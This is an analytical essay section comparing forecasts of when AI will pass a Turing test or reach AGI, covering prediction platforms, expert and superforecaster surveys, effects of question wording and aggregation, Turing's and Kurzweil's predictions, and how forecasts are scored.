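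The test can't be applied to the much larger fall of 2022 and 2023, because only medians are available from those years. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of expected values, however much it swings, can't by itself show that a forecaster was irrational. Medians without quartiles have the same weakness, because they don't show how uncertain the forecaster was. A twenty-year jump is surprising from a forecaster who was sure of the date to within five years, but not from one whose range ran from next year to the next century.

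Even with complete records, the general AI question would be only one case. Suppose that in 2021 a forecaster reasonably gave fast progress a 10% chance. If fast progress then occurred, that forecaster would have kept revising the forecast in the same direction for years, because each surprise followed from the same underlying fact. The weakly general AI question adds little evidence, since forecasts on both questions moved in response to the same news.

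Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 people's forecasts on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found a different fault from the one Yudkowsky described. The forecasts moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Those questions settled much sooner than the general AI question will, so forecasters may not overreact in the same way here. If they do, part of the swing from 2030 to 2033 and back was overreaction, and the latest fall may be too large as well.

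## What tournaments and expert surveys say

Anyone with an account can forecast on Metaculus, so its medians depend on who chooses to take part. Researchers have also asked selected groups about advanced AI, such as forecasters with good records and scientists who publish on AI. Most of these groups gave later dates than the platforms, some by decades. But few of them forecast when an AI would pass a Turing test. The largest and most recent surveys were about when machines will be able to do people's work, which may be a much harder milestone.

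### Groups that forecast a Turing test

The closest match to the general AI question comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had top records on short-range questions in earlier tournaments. They worked in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

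One question asked when a single AI system would first meet four criteria: reliably passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answering questions well in many fields, doing well on the interview-level APPS problems, and learning Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours of play or less. Three come from the general AI question and one from the weakly general AI question; the model car is left out. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, gives these figures.

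| Group | Forecasters | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32 to 34 | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 |
| All experts | 23 to 24 | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 |
| Specialists in AI | 9 | 2046 | 2029 to 2100 |

When the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, Metaculus's median for the general AI question was 2040. On a very similar list of requirements, the experts' date was six years later and the superforecasters' was twenty years later. Differences in wording can hardly account for a twenty-year gap. The tournament required that the system be "trained, tested, and publicly known of", so somebody had to run the Turing test, while Metaculus uses the date of the first public description. That might add a few years to the tournament's dates, but the tournament also dropped the model car requirement, which should have made them earlier.

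The superforecasters put only about a 5% chance on a date before 2035. Metaculus forecasters now give general AI about a 50% chance of arriving by April 2030.

The teams' written explanations show that they knew about the same models as everyone else but disagreed about how to extrapolate from them. One team reasoned that if language models kept improving as they had between GPT-2 and GPT-3, a machine might meet the Turing test requirement within a decade. Members of the same team who forecast later dates pointed to about 75 years of AI research and the many optimistic predictions that had failed in that time. Other forecasters argued that deep learning, the method behind all these models, would need another breakthrough first. Some wanted to defer to Metaculus because of its forecasting record.

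The tournament's results give little help in choosing between the two medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the questions that had settled by mid-2025. The groups answering the date question were also small, since fewer than half of the superforecasters and about a quarter of the experts gave a date.

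On 21 January 2023, less than three months after the tournament's forecasts closed, eight members of the forecasting group Samotsvety gave much earlier dates. They forecast when somebody would develop a system capable of passing an adversarial Turing test, even if nobody had run the test. To pass, the AI would need at least half the judges to rate it as more human than at least a third of the foils, which is slightly stricter than the one-fifth required in Metaculus question 11861.

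Samotsvety's test also had a better-informed human opponent, who would know more than 95% of the population and could consult experts on various topics. In 2023 this made the test harder for a machine, because a judge could ask a specialist question that the human would get right and the machine might get wrong. It could make the test easier for a model of late 2026, because the model would have to hide less of its knowledge to pass as human.

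The group gave a 31% chance of such a system by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The members' median dates averaged 2041, but two late answers, 2050 and 2060, pulled the average up. The other six were between 2034 and 2039, and the median of all eight was 2038.

Samotsvety had previously put the chance of AGI by late 2042 at 32%, and its new forecast for roughly that date was about 50%. Members attributed the change to spending more time on the subject, relying less on general base rates, and gaining experience with the newest systems. ChatGPT came out after the tournament closed and before they met. They also thought an AI of this kind by 2030 would be about a fifth more likely if China did not blockade or invade Taiwan.

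A commenter on the forum post *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* found the tournament's questions hard to compare with Samotsvety's, but thought the forecasts differed enough to indicate a real disagreement. The commenter guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer than the tournament's superforecasters and understood the technology better. Self-selection could also explain the difference, as Samotsvety warned that the members most interested in AI may have been the ones who took part.

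*How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a much older survey of 21 people who had attended a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. Their median date for a 50% chance of a machine passing a Turing test was 2040. People who attend such a conference probably expect this sooner than most researchers do. Still, Metaculus's date in October 2022, thirteen years after the conference, was also 2040.

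### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its best-known question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a standard that covers far more than conversation. Respondents are told to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines and to assume that science continues without a major disruption.

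*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the dates by which researchers' combined forecasts reached 50%. In 2016 the date was 2061, and in 2022 it was 2060. By autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

Their forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, and the predicted dates moved only one year earlier on average. For 11 of the tasks, they moved later. Perhaps the new models made researchers more optimistic about the thousands of tasks the survey didn't list. Or the broad question may be so hard that people answer it according to how excited they are about AI. In that case, the thirteen-year change is weaker evidence than it seems.

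AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But the researchers' date for at least one task seems to have moved later. In 2023 they expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2050. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the median in the newer survey as about 2054. Todd also reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems the month the survey came out, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Answers from December 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what researchers believe now.

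These surveys give at most a rough latest date for when a machine could pass the Turing test. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably also imitate a person, so the ability to pass should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. The survey dates don't show how much earlier it would arrive, or when somebody would run a two-hour test.

### The 2026 expert panel

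More recent expert forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys this panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. The institute asked the panel about AGI in the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

Under the definition, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It does not have to seem human or control a robot.

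According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, because the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The other dates need the same adjustment. The institute's heading combines the two answers as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which a reader could easily take to mean a 50% chance by then.

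| By | Chance, assuming it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the overall median is about 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate because it multiplies the median answers to two questions, and experts who gave a high probability may also have given early years.

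The date also depends on opinion, because the experts are forecasting when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Each expert therefore has to predict both the technology and their colleagues' reactions to it. A system could meet the definition for years before most of a mixed panel accepted that it outperformed good professionals in every office job. The panel might also agree too early, if its members judged by a general impression and didn't check the rule about cost. A delay seems more likely, since a single occupation that AI handles badly would give sceptics a reason to disagree.

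The 2022 tournament included a similar question about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes about advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this about a 21% chance by 2050, and the experts about 46%. Both groups' 2026 answers to the panel's question imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, with the superforecasters' slightly higher because their conditional median was 2047. The questions and the experts were different, but the superforecasters' forecasts seem to have moved close to the experts'.

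Other answers from the panel show the same pattern. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Panellists also rated how important AI will be in 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 and the experts by 0.20.

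The panel's answers are seven months old. While the survey was still open, METR published a result for Anthropic's Mythos model that fell within the range panellists were forecasting for the end of the year. The survey also closed six months before Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward sharply.

### How the wording changes the answer

Some of the differences between surveys come from how the questions are worded. In the 2023 survey of researchers, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The researchers gave 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

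Grace and colleagues don't know what caused this 69-year difference, but they suggest several possibilities. The people who forecast occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Full automation may seem further off to someone picturing a surgeon at work than to someone reading the phrase "every task". Some respondents may also have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or given the date when employers would adopt the machines. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

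The survey also asked for dates in two ways. Half of the respondents were given a probability and estimated the number of years, and the other half were given a number of years and estimated the probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers for high-level machine intelligence.

| What respondents received | What they had to give | Median answer |
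|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | Number of years | 5 years |
| 50% chance | Number of years | 20 years |
| 90% chance | Number of years | 50 years |
| 10 years | Chance by then | 10% |
| 20 years | Chance by then | 30% |
| 40 years | Chance by then | 50% |

Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years, while those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%. AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so the difference comes from the wording. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and found that the 50% point was 17 years away in one version and 34 in the other. They don't know which is more accurate, and the published date of 2047 gives the two equal weight.

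This effect can't explain why the tournament's dates were so late. Its forecasters named the years for given probabilities (5%, 50% and 95%), which usually produces earlier dates. The LEAP panel's experts also named a year. If both groups had instead given probabilities for a list of years, their medians might well have been even later, and further from Metaculus's.

The LEAP panel also seems to have given inconsistent answers when the description of advanced AI changed. *Introducing LEAP*, which summarises its first results, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. Yet the panel's 2026 answers imply only a 20% chance that most panellists will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. Part of the difference may come from comparing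 an average with a median. A reader disputed the 23%, arguing that the summary had misreported the responses.

### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date in the 2023 survey from the researchers' answers. Each researcher gave three points, each with a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to them. For every future year, it then averaged the probabilities from all the researchers' curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047.

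AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each researcher's three points. The distribution has only two parameters, so it can match two of the points exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that some of the fits were poor. In one case, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the chance under the fitted curve was 99.98%. He replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through all three points, but this hardly changed the combined forecast, so the poor fits don't seriously affect the headline dates.

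How analysts combine the curves matters more. If five researchers give chances of 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90% for some year, the mean is 33% and the median is 10%. A few optimists can raise the mean for an early year, and a few sceptics can lower it for a late year, so a combined forecast that uses means is more spread out than one that uses medians. Most people in the 2023 survey thought it very unlikely that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2040 or 2060, while a minority thought it probable.

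Averaging the years themselves would be much worse. When respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 20, but the mean was about 1,300 because a few people gave enormous numbers.

Adamczewski recalculated the survey's results using the median of the researchers' probabilities instead of the mean, and combining the questions about tasks and occupations. His date for a 50% chance was 2073, 26 years later than the published date of 2047 for tasks. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here, but he is more confident about combining the two questions. He also found that people quote the date for tasks far more often than the much later one for occupations, which the claim that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 leaves out.

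He recommends quoting a range instead of a single date, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even that range doesn't show how much the researchers disagree. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The researchers also seem to underestimate this disagreement, since only 10% thought their own date for high-level machine intelligence differed "a lot" from the typical researcher's.

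Metaculus also averages its forecasters' curves for date questions, so the choice between mean and median can't explain much of the difference between its forecasts and the published AI Impacts survey results.

### Who answers

People who build AI can answer surveys very differently from the public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked employees of Anthropic and a sample of US adults whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 91% of the employees expected it, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the employees also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

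The employees may know more, since they see models before the public does and use them for work that AI does well. They may also have joined Anthropic because they already expected rapid progress, and the company's success depends on that progress. The survey results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but they show how strongly the choice of respondents can affect a forecast.

In the 2023 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. By contrast, when AI Impacts expanded its recruitment from two conferences in 2022 to six publication venues in 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the additional venues made no notable difference.

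Metaculus has the least control over who takes part. Its forecasters choose the questions they answer, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to follow a question about it than people who think the idea is nonsense. That could make its medians too early. But interested people also tend to have followed the research more closely, so adding years to the medians isn't a safe correction.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

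The table compares the sources by what they asked and when.

| Source | What the date refers to | Asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel | A machine passes a Turing test | 2009 | 2040 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2016 | 2061 |
| AI Impacts survey | The same | 2022 | 2060 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Two-hour Turing test and three other criteria, tested and publicly known | October 2022 | 2060 |
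| Tournament experts | The same | October 2022 | 2046 |
| Metaculus | The general AI question | October 2022 | 2040 |
| Samotsvety | A system exists that could pass against a very well-informed human | January 2023 | 2041 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Autumn 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Autumn 2023 | 2116 |
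| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | April to May 2026 | About 2057 (2050 if it happens before 2100) |
| Metaculus | The general AI question | June 2026 | 2033 |

The LEAP panel and Metaculus forecasts were made within about two months of each other in 2026, but their medians were about 24 years apart. The tournament gives some idea of how much of this gap comes from differences in definitions, because its experts and superforecasters answered several questions about advanced AI in the same few months.

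A follow-up survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the experts gave it 25%. The superforecasters who had forecast the four-part test gave it a 50% chance by 2060, and the experts gave it the same chance by 2046. More people took part in the follow-up, and they worked alone and without incentives, but those differences probably don't explain such a large drop. Hadshar's figures suggest that many of these forecasters expected a machine to pass a two-hour Turing test decades before AI could take over people's work.

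Metaculus forecasters seem to expect the opposite. In the summer 2026 listing, they expected superintelligence only 28 months after weakly general AI. People who believe that would presumably expect the LEAP panel's version of AGI not long after the Turing test is passed, allowing a few more years for prices to fall and the panel to agree. On that view, the definitions explain only a small part of the 24-year gap, and most of it comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

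For the experts, the definitions may explain most of the difference. In 2022, when the experts and Metaculus forecast nearly the same list of achievements, their dates were only six years apart. The next year, the researchers in the AI Impacts survey moved their date for high-level machine intelligence thirteen years earlier. That was a bigger change than the one in Metaculus's median over the winter of 2022 to 2023, so there is no sign that the gap widened for experts in general. If the gap was still six years in June 2026, experts would have given the four-part test a date of around 2039. The remaining 18 years would then come from what the panel's question adds to a Turing test: the ability to do nearly all office work, the limit on cost and the need for agreement.

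That estimate relies on about two dozen experts from 2022, only nine of them AI specialists, and assumes that today's panellists think like them. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives 2053, but that date is much less believable because the superforecasters have changed their views more than the experts have since 2022. None of the surveys in the table has included a question about a long Turing test since January 2023. Asking the LEAP panel Metaculus question 11861, with the same wording, would show whether its experts disagree with the platforms' forecasts about the test itself or only about what comes after it.

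## Turing-test predictions that have come due or soon will

Most of the forecasts on the platforms and in the surveys won't come due for years, but a few predictions about Turing tests have already reached their deadlines, and a bet made in 2002 ends in three years.

### Turing's predictions of 1950 and 1952

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wrote that in about fifty years "it will be possible" to program computers to play his game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He did not say that anyone would demonstrate this. He specified computers with storage for about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes.

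That was a good guess about hardware, since a well-equipped home computer had about that much working memory in 2000. But no program had fooled 30% of judges in an open conversation by then. In the 2008 Loebner contest, a chatbot called Elbot fooled three of its twelve judges in five-minute split-screen conversations, one short of passing Turing's 30%.

The first convincing success in a controlled experiment came in 2024, when Jones and Bergen reported that judges in five-minute, one-to-one conversations mistook GPT-4 with a persona for a human 54% of the time. Their three-party games followed in 2025. By those results, Turing was 24 or 25 years too optimistic. Judging by the size of the programs that eventually succeeded, a computer of 2000 probably could not have run such a program even if somebody had written it. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up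 about 6,500 times the storage Turing allowed.

On a looser reading, Turing was too pessimistic. In 1972, physicians found it hard to tell whether a transcript came from a conversation with a person or with PARRY, a chatbot that imitated a paranoid patient. A psychiatric interview covers a narrow subject, though, and physicians could attribute strange answers to paranoia. A simple program can also get close to the 30% mark when judges are inattentive. In the San Diego games of 2025, online volunteers picked ELIZA as the human 27% of the time.

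Turing gave a much later date in a 1952 BBC radio discussion. The mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said it would take at least 100 years, which means 2052 or later. Either he had become more pessimistic in two years, or he was thinking of a much more searching test than five minutes with an average judge.

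Going by the San Diego games, the 1950 prediction was 25 years too early. Judges in those games could ask whatever they liked. If that counts as a test with no questions barred, the 1952 prediction was at least 27 years too late. If only a long test with determined judges counts, the 1952 prediction could still turn out to be right.

### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014, the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations at the Royal Society in London. Kevin Warwick, who organised the event for the University of Reading, announced that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time. He pointed out that the conversations were unrestricted and that the event included more side-by-side comparisons than any before it.

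In *Ray Kurzweil and others say Turing test not passed*, Kastrenakes accepted that the chatbot had met the competition's own standard but reported that many experts rejected the claim that it had passed the Turing test. Critics objected to its persona, a boy writing in a second language, and to the 30% pass mark, which Turing had offered only as a prediction. The sample was also small. With thirty judges, a program whose true success rate is 25% would fool ten or more about one time in five.

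*How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) records how Kapor and Kurzweil judged the result. When the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether it was rigorous enough to settle their bet, Kapor replied, "Not at all." Kurzweil agreed and published a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot to show how poor it was. Kurzweil would have won the bet if the result had counted, so his rejection carries more weight than Kapor's. Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

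However, Goostman's score is hard to dismiss as a test of Turing's 1950 prediction. Turing predicted that by about 2000 a program would fool 30% of average judges after five minutes, and Goostman fooled 33%, fourteen years late. The critics showed that this is a poor measure of intelligence, but that criticism applies to Turing's threshold as much as to the chatbot.

### Questions that fell due at the end of 2025

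One of the oldest questions on Metaculus, number 73, is *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* "Silver" refers to the Loebner silver medal. In the latest available record, from December 2024, the question was closed to new forecasts but not yet settled. The community prediction from 791 forecasters was 60%, and the middle half of forecasts fell between 40% and 75%.

Three months later, GPT-4.5 beat the human foils in San Diego. Whether that makes the answer "yes" depends on the same dispute as the weakly general AI question. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the Loebner finals, in which each judge spent 100 minutes asking questions over four rounds. Nobody seems to have published a text-only test that demanding, with informed judges, before the end of 2025. An administrator could also resolve the question as ambiguous, as Metaculus did with its small question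 on the medal.

A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The community's 60% forecast scores better than that if the answer is "yes" (0.16) and worse if it is "no" (0.36). The answer depends on how an administrator interprets the word "silver".

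The Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had a vaguer rule. It would pay out if somebody had achieved weak AGI by the end of the year and "industry experts" agreed. When the market opened, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. In March 2025, the latest date with an available price, the market's 268 traders put the chance at 29%.

The market's creator planned to use their own judgement and common sense to decide whether most experts agreed, without applying Metaculus's criteria strictly. They expected AI to deserve the label by the deadline but doubted the experts would admit it, so they bet "no" on a market that they would resolve themselves. One trader complained that asking industry experts was like asking car salesmen how good the car is. Another asked what would happen if experts declared weak AGI while Montezuma's Revenge remained unsolved,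 and the discussion doesn't include an answer.

Turing had designed his test to avoid this kind of argument. He began his paper by dismissing as absurd the idea that an opinion poll could settle whether machines think. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI was still open in the summer of 2026, so by its criteria the answer to the market's question was "no". Experts would probably have given the same answer. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published that September by the AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, found no generally accepted test for AGI, even after OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia had said AGI was here.

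The writer Rob Toews predicted in *Forbes* that an AI system would pass a Turing test for speech in 2025. He considered the typed test already solved but thought speech would need further advances, such as replies with almost no delay. A Manifold market, *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech*, was to be settled by Toews's own review of the year, and it settled as "no" on 15 December 2025. A Manifold listing, apparently from that autumn, had shown it at 76%, which gives a poor score of 0.58. Only 18 people had traded on it. The result is consistent with that year's speech experiment, in which every system failed badly.

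In mid-2023, Metaculus gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by July 2024, which the essay on the Loebner Prize described as hard to imagine. A reader commenting on the essay argued from OpenAI's training and testing times that GPT-5 could not appear before September 2024, and that nothing else seemed likely to reach weakly general AI in time. The reader was right, as GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Metaculus's forecast may have been right too, since events with a 25% chance usually don't happen.

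### Scoring the same prediction as early or late

The verdicts on these cases vary with the test used to score them.

| Prediction | Due | Lenient scoring | Strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | About 2000 | Met in 1972 by PARRY, or in 2014 by Goostman | Met in 2025 by GPT-4.5 against human foils |
| Turing, 1952 | 2052 or later | Wrong since 2025 | Still open |
| Silver Turing test, 60% | End of 2025 | Yes | No |
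| Weak AGI, 29% | End of 2025 | Probably no | No |
| Speech test, 76% | End of 2025 | No | No |

When the San Diego results appeared in 2025, a trader on *AGI When?* pointed out that the games had lasted five minutes, while the market required at least two hours. The trader still called the result strong evidence that AI could pass the full test or soon would, and had bought shares in an answer of 2025 or 2026. If a system capable of passing the two-hour test exists by the end of this month, the bet was right, but it may be years before anyone knows.

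Under strict scoring, the answer to all three questions due in 2025 is "no". If the three forecasts were well calibrated and independent, the chance of that would be 0.40 × 0.71 × 0.24, or about 7%. This is only weak evidence that forecasters were too optimistic about short deadlines, because all three questions depended on the same advances in AI and the prices date from different times before the deadline. Changing the first answer to "yes" would remove most of the evidence. Turing's two predictions can't correct for this, since he gave no probabilities and the two point in opposite directions.

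### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test. It was the first bet administered by the Long Now Foundation. Kapor predicted that no machine would have passed "by 2029", though the detailed terms give Kurzweil until the end of that year. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

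A committee of three is in charge of the test under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002). Each bettor takes a seat or names someone to fill it, and together they choose the third member. If they can't agree, the foundation decides. The committee appoints three judges and three human foils who are strangers to the judges. It doesn't have to choose experts.

Each judge exchanges typed messages with the machine and with each foil for two hours each, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A session must include at least three trials. The foils must respond as humanly as possible, and both they and the machine may invent their life stories.

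To pass, the machine must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the machine's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils.

Even a perfect imitator could easily fail. If the judges couldn't tell the machine from the foils, and each ranked all four at random and called the one in last place a machine, the machine would pass a trial 9 times in 16, or about 56% of the time. The ranking alone would decide the result, because a machine that two judges put last, and so call a machine, always fails the ranking too.

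The rules don't say how to combine the three trials, and the choice makes an enormous difference to this imaginary machine.

| Successes required in three trials | Chance that a perfect imitator passes |
|---|---|
| At least one | 92% |
| At least two | 59% |
| All three | 18% |

The 85% forecast on Barnett's Metaculus question is therefore hard to justify if the machine must pass two trials out of three in a single session. It is easier to justify if one success is enough, if Kurzweil gets several sessions, or if the machine seems more human than the foils, as GPT-4.5 did in the short games.

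Another rule may cause trouble by 2029. The judges and foils must not have had their intelligence "enhanced" by machine intelligence, including through the use of an external computer. Read literally, this rule could exclude anyone who uses a chatbot to think through problems. The two men can change a rule if they agree it is unfair or impossible to follow, and they would probably need to clarify this one.

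#### Their arguments after 24 years

Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of their knowledge of bodies, feelings and the physical world is never written down. A machine that learned from scanned books would lack this knowledge, and a clever judge could expose it by asking about the things that matter most to people. He accepted that a machine might get a perfect SAT score or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought those depended on remembering facts. He also pointed to a history of excessive optimism in AI, including the 1980s boom in "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules and failed outside narrow subjects.

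Kurzweil based his argument on exponential growth in computing. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations a second to estimate that a human brain performs 20 million billion operations a second, and he expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that before 2020. He expected the software to come from studying the brain. He thought scanners the size of blood cells could travel through its capillaries within 20 to 25 years, and that engineers would copy the brain's methods and then educate the machine. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (Kurzweil, 2002), he called Kapor's essay a thorough statement of the classic objections.

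Kurzweil was right about the hardware, as the fastest supercomputers passed his figure in 2013, but wrong about how the software would be developed. The tiny scanners don't exist, and developers built today's language models by training them on huge amounts of text, the method Kapor thought would fail. Kurzweil did expect machines to read all of human literature, but only after they had mastered basic language.

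Kapor underestimated how much a machine could learn about people from their writing, but he may have been right about where it would be weakest. Finnish judges did better when they asked about memories and feelings, and the model in the rock-climbing test couldn't talk convincingly about fear. A judge with two hours could spend nearly all of that time on such subjects.

Kurzweil also claimed that no set of tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed test without fully human-level intelligence. The short games don't refute this, because he had a much harder test in mind. He expected a machine to reach the human level first and then "soar past it", but AI has already surpassed nearly everyone in mathematics, and nobody yet knows whether it can pass as human in a two-hour conversation.

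#### Where the bet stands

In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), Kurzweil repeated his 1999 prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2029. He says several hundred experts discussed the prediction at a conference at Stanford in 2000, and about 80% agreed that machines would get there but thought it would take a century. He means more by AGI than a system that converses well. In an October 2024 interview, he described one that equals or beats every human at everything that person can do.

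In another interview, which Coconote transcribed, Kurzweil said that progress might be a year or two ahead of schedule but that he was still saying 2029. He also said that the definition of the Turing test "is not precise" and that people would claim a pass early. His position had therefore changed little since he rejected Goostman. Neither Kapor nor the foundation seems to have said publicly what the 2025 and 2026 results mean for the bet.

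Kurzweil, another committee member or the foundation can call a session at any time and choose the machine, but a committee member who wants one before the final session has to find the money. The foundation can refuse to run more than two of these early sessions, and none appears to have taken place. AGI Society's comparison from September 2026 listed evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game but none from GPT-6 Astra, so the newest systems may not have had even a short public test.

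The final session is due in 2029. Kurzweil worked at Google as of late 2024, so he may be able to obtain a strong model and have somebody train it to pose as a person. He will also need a committee that has agreed on the remaining rules, three judges who can each give at least 24 hours for three trials, and human foils who have not relied too heavily on a chatbot. Kapor wins if no machine has passed by the end of that year, even if the reason is that the test could not be arranged.

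## How accurate and well calibrated forecasts about AI have been

Few predictions about Turing tests have reached their target dates, so the best evidence on AI forecasters comes from other questions, such as how well a model would do on a mathematics test or how much money AI companies would make. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, and superforecasters have done so more than experts. But nearly all the forecasts scored so far looked no more than about three years ahead.

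### How to score a forecast

The standard measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random does worse, averaging 0.33.

A survey about AI in 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up. The squared gaps between the forecasts and the outcomes are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have given a slightly better average of 0.25. Forecasters leaned the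 right way on two of the three questions, but their error on the third was large enough to outweigh that.

Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can expect a score of 0.09 on questions where the best possible forecast is 90%, but 0.24 where it is 60%. A score of 0.2 may therefore be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones.

A forecast of when an event will happen is equivalent to many yes-or-no forecasts of whether it will have happened by each day. Averaging their Brier scores gives the continuous ranked probability score. A simpler check is to count how many events fall between the first and third quartiles of their forecasts. About half should, but with 40 events a well-calibrated forecaster's count could easily be from 14 to 26 by chance.

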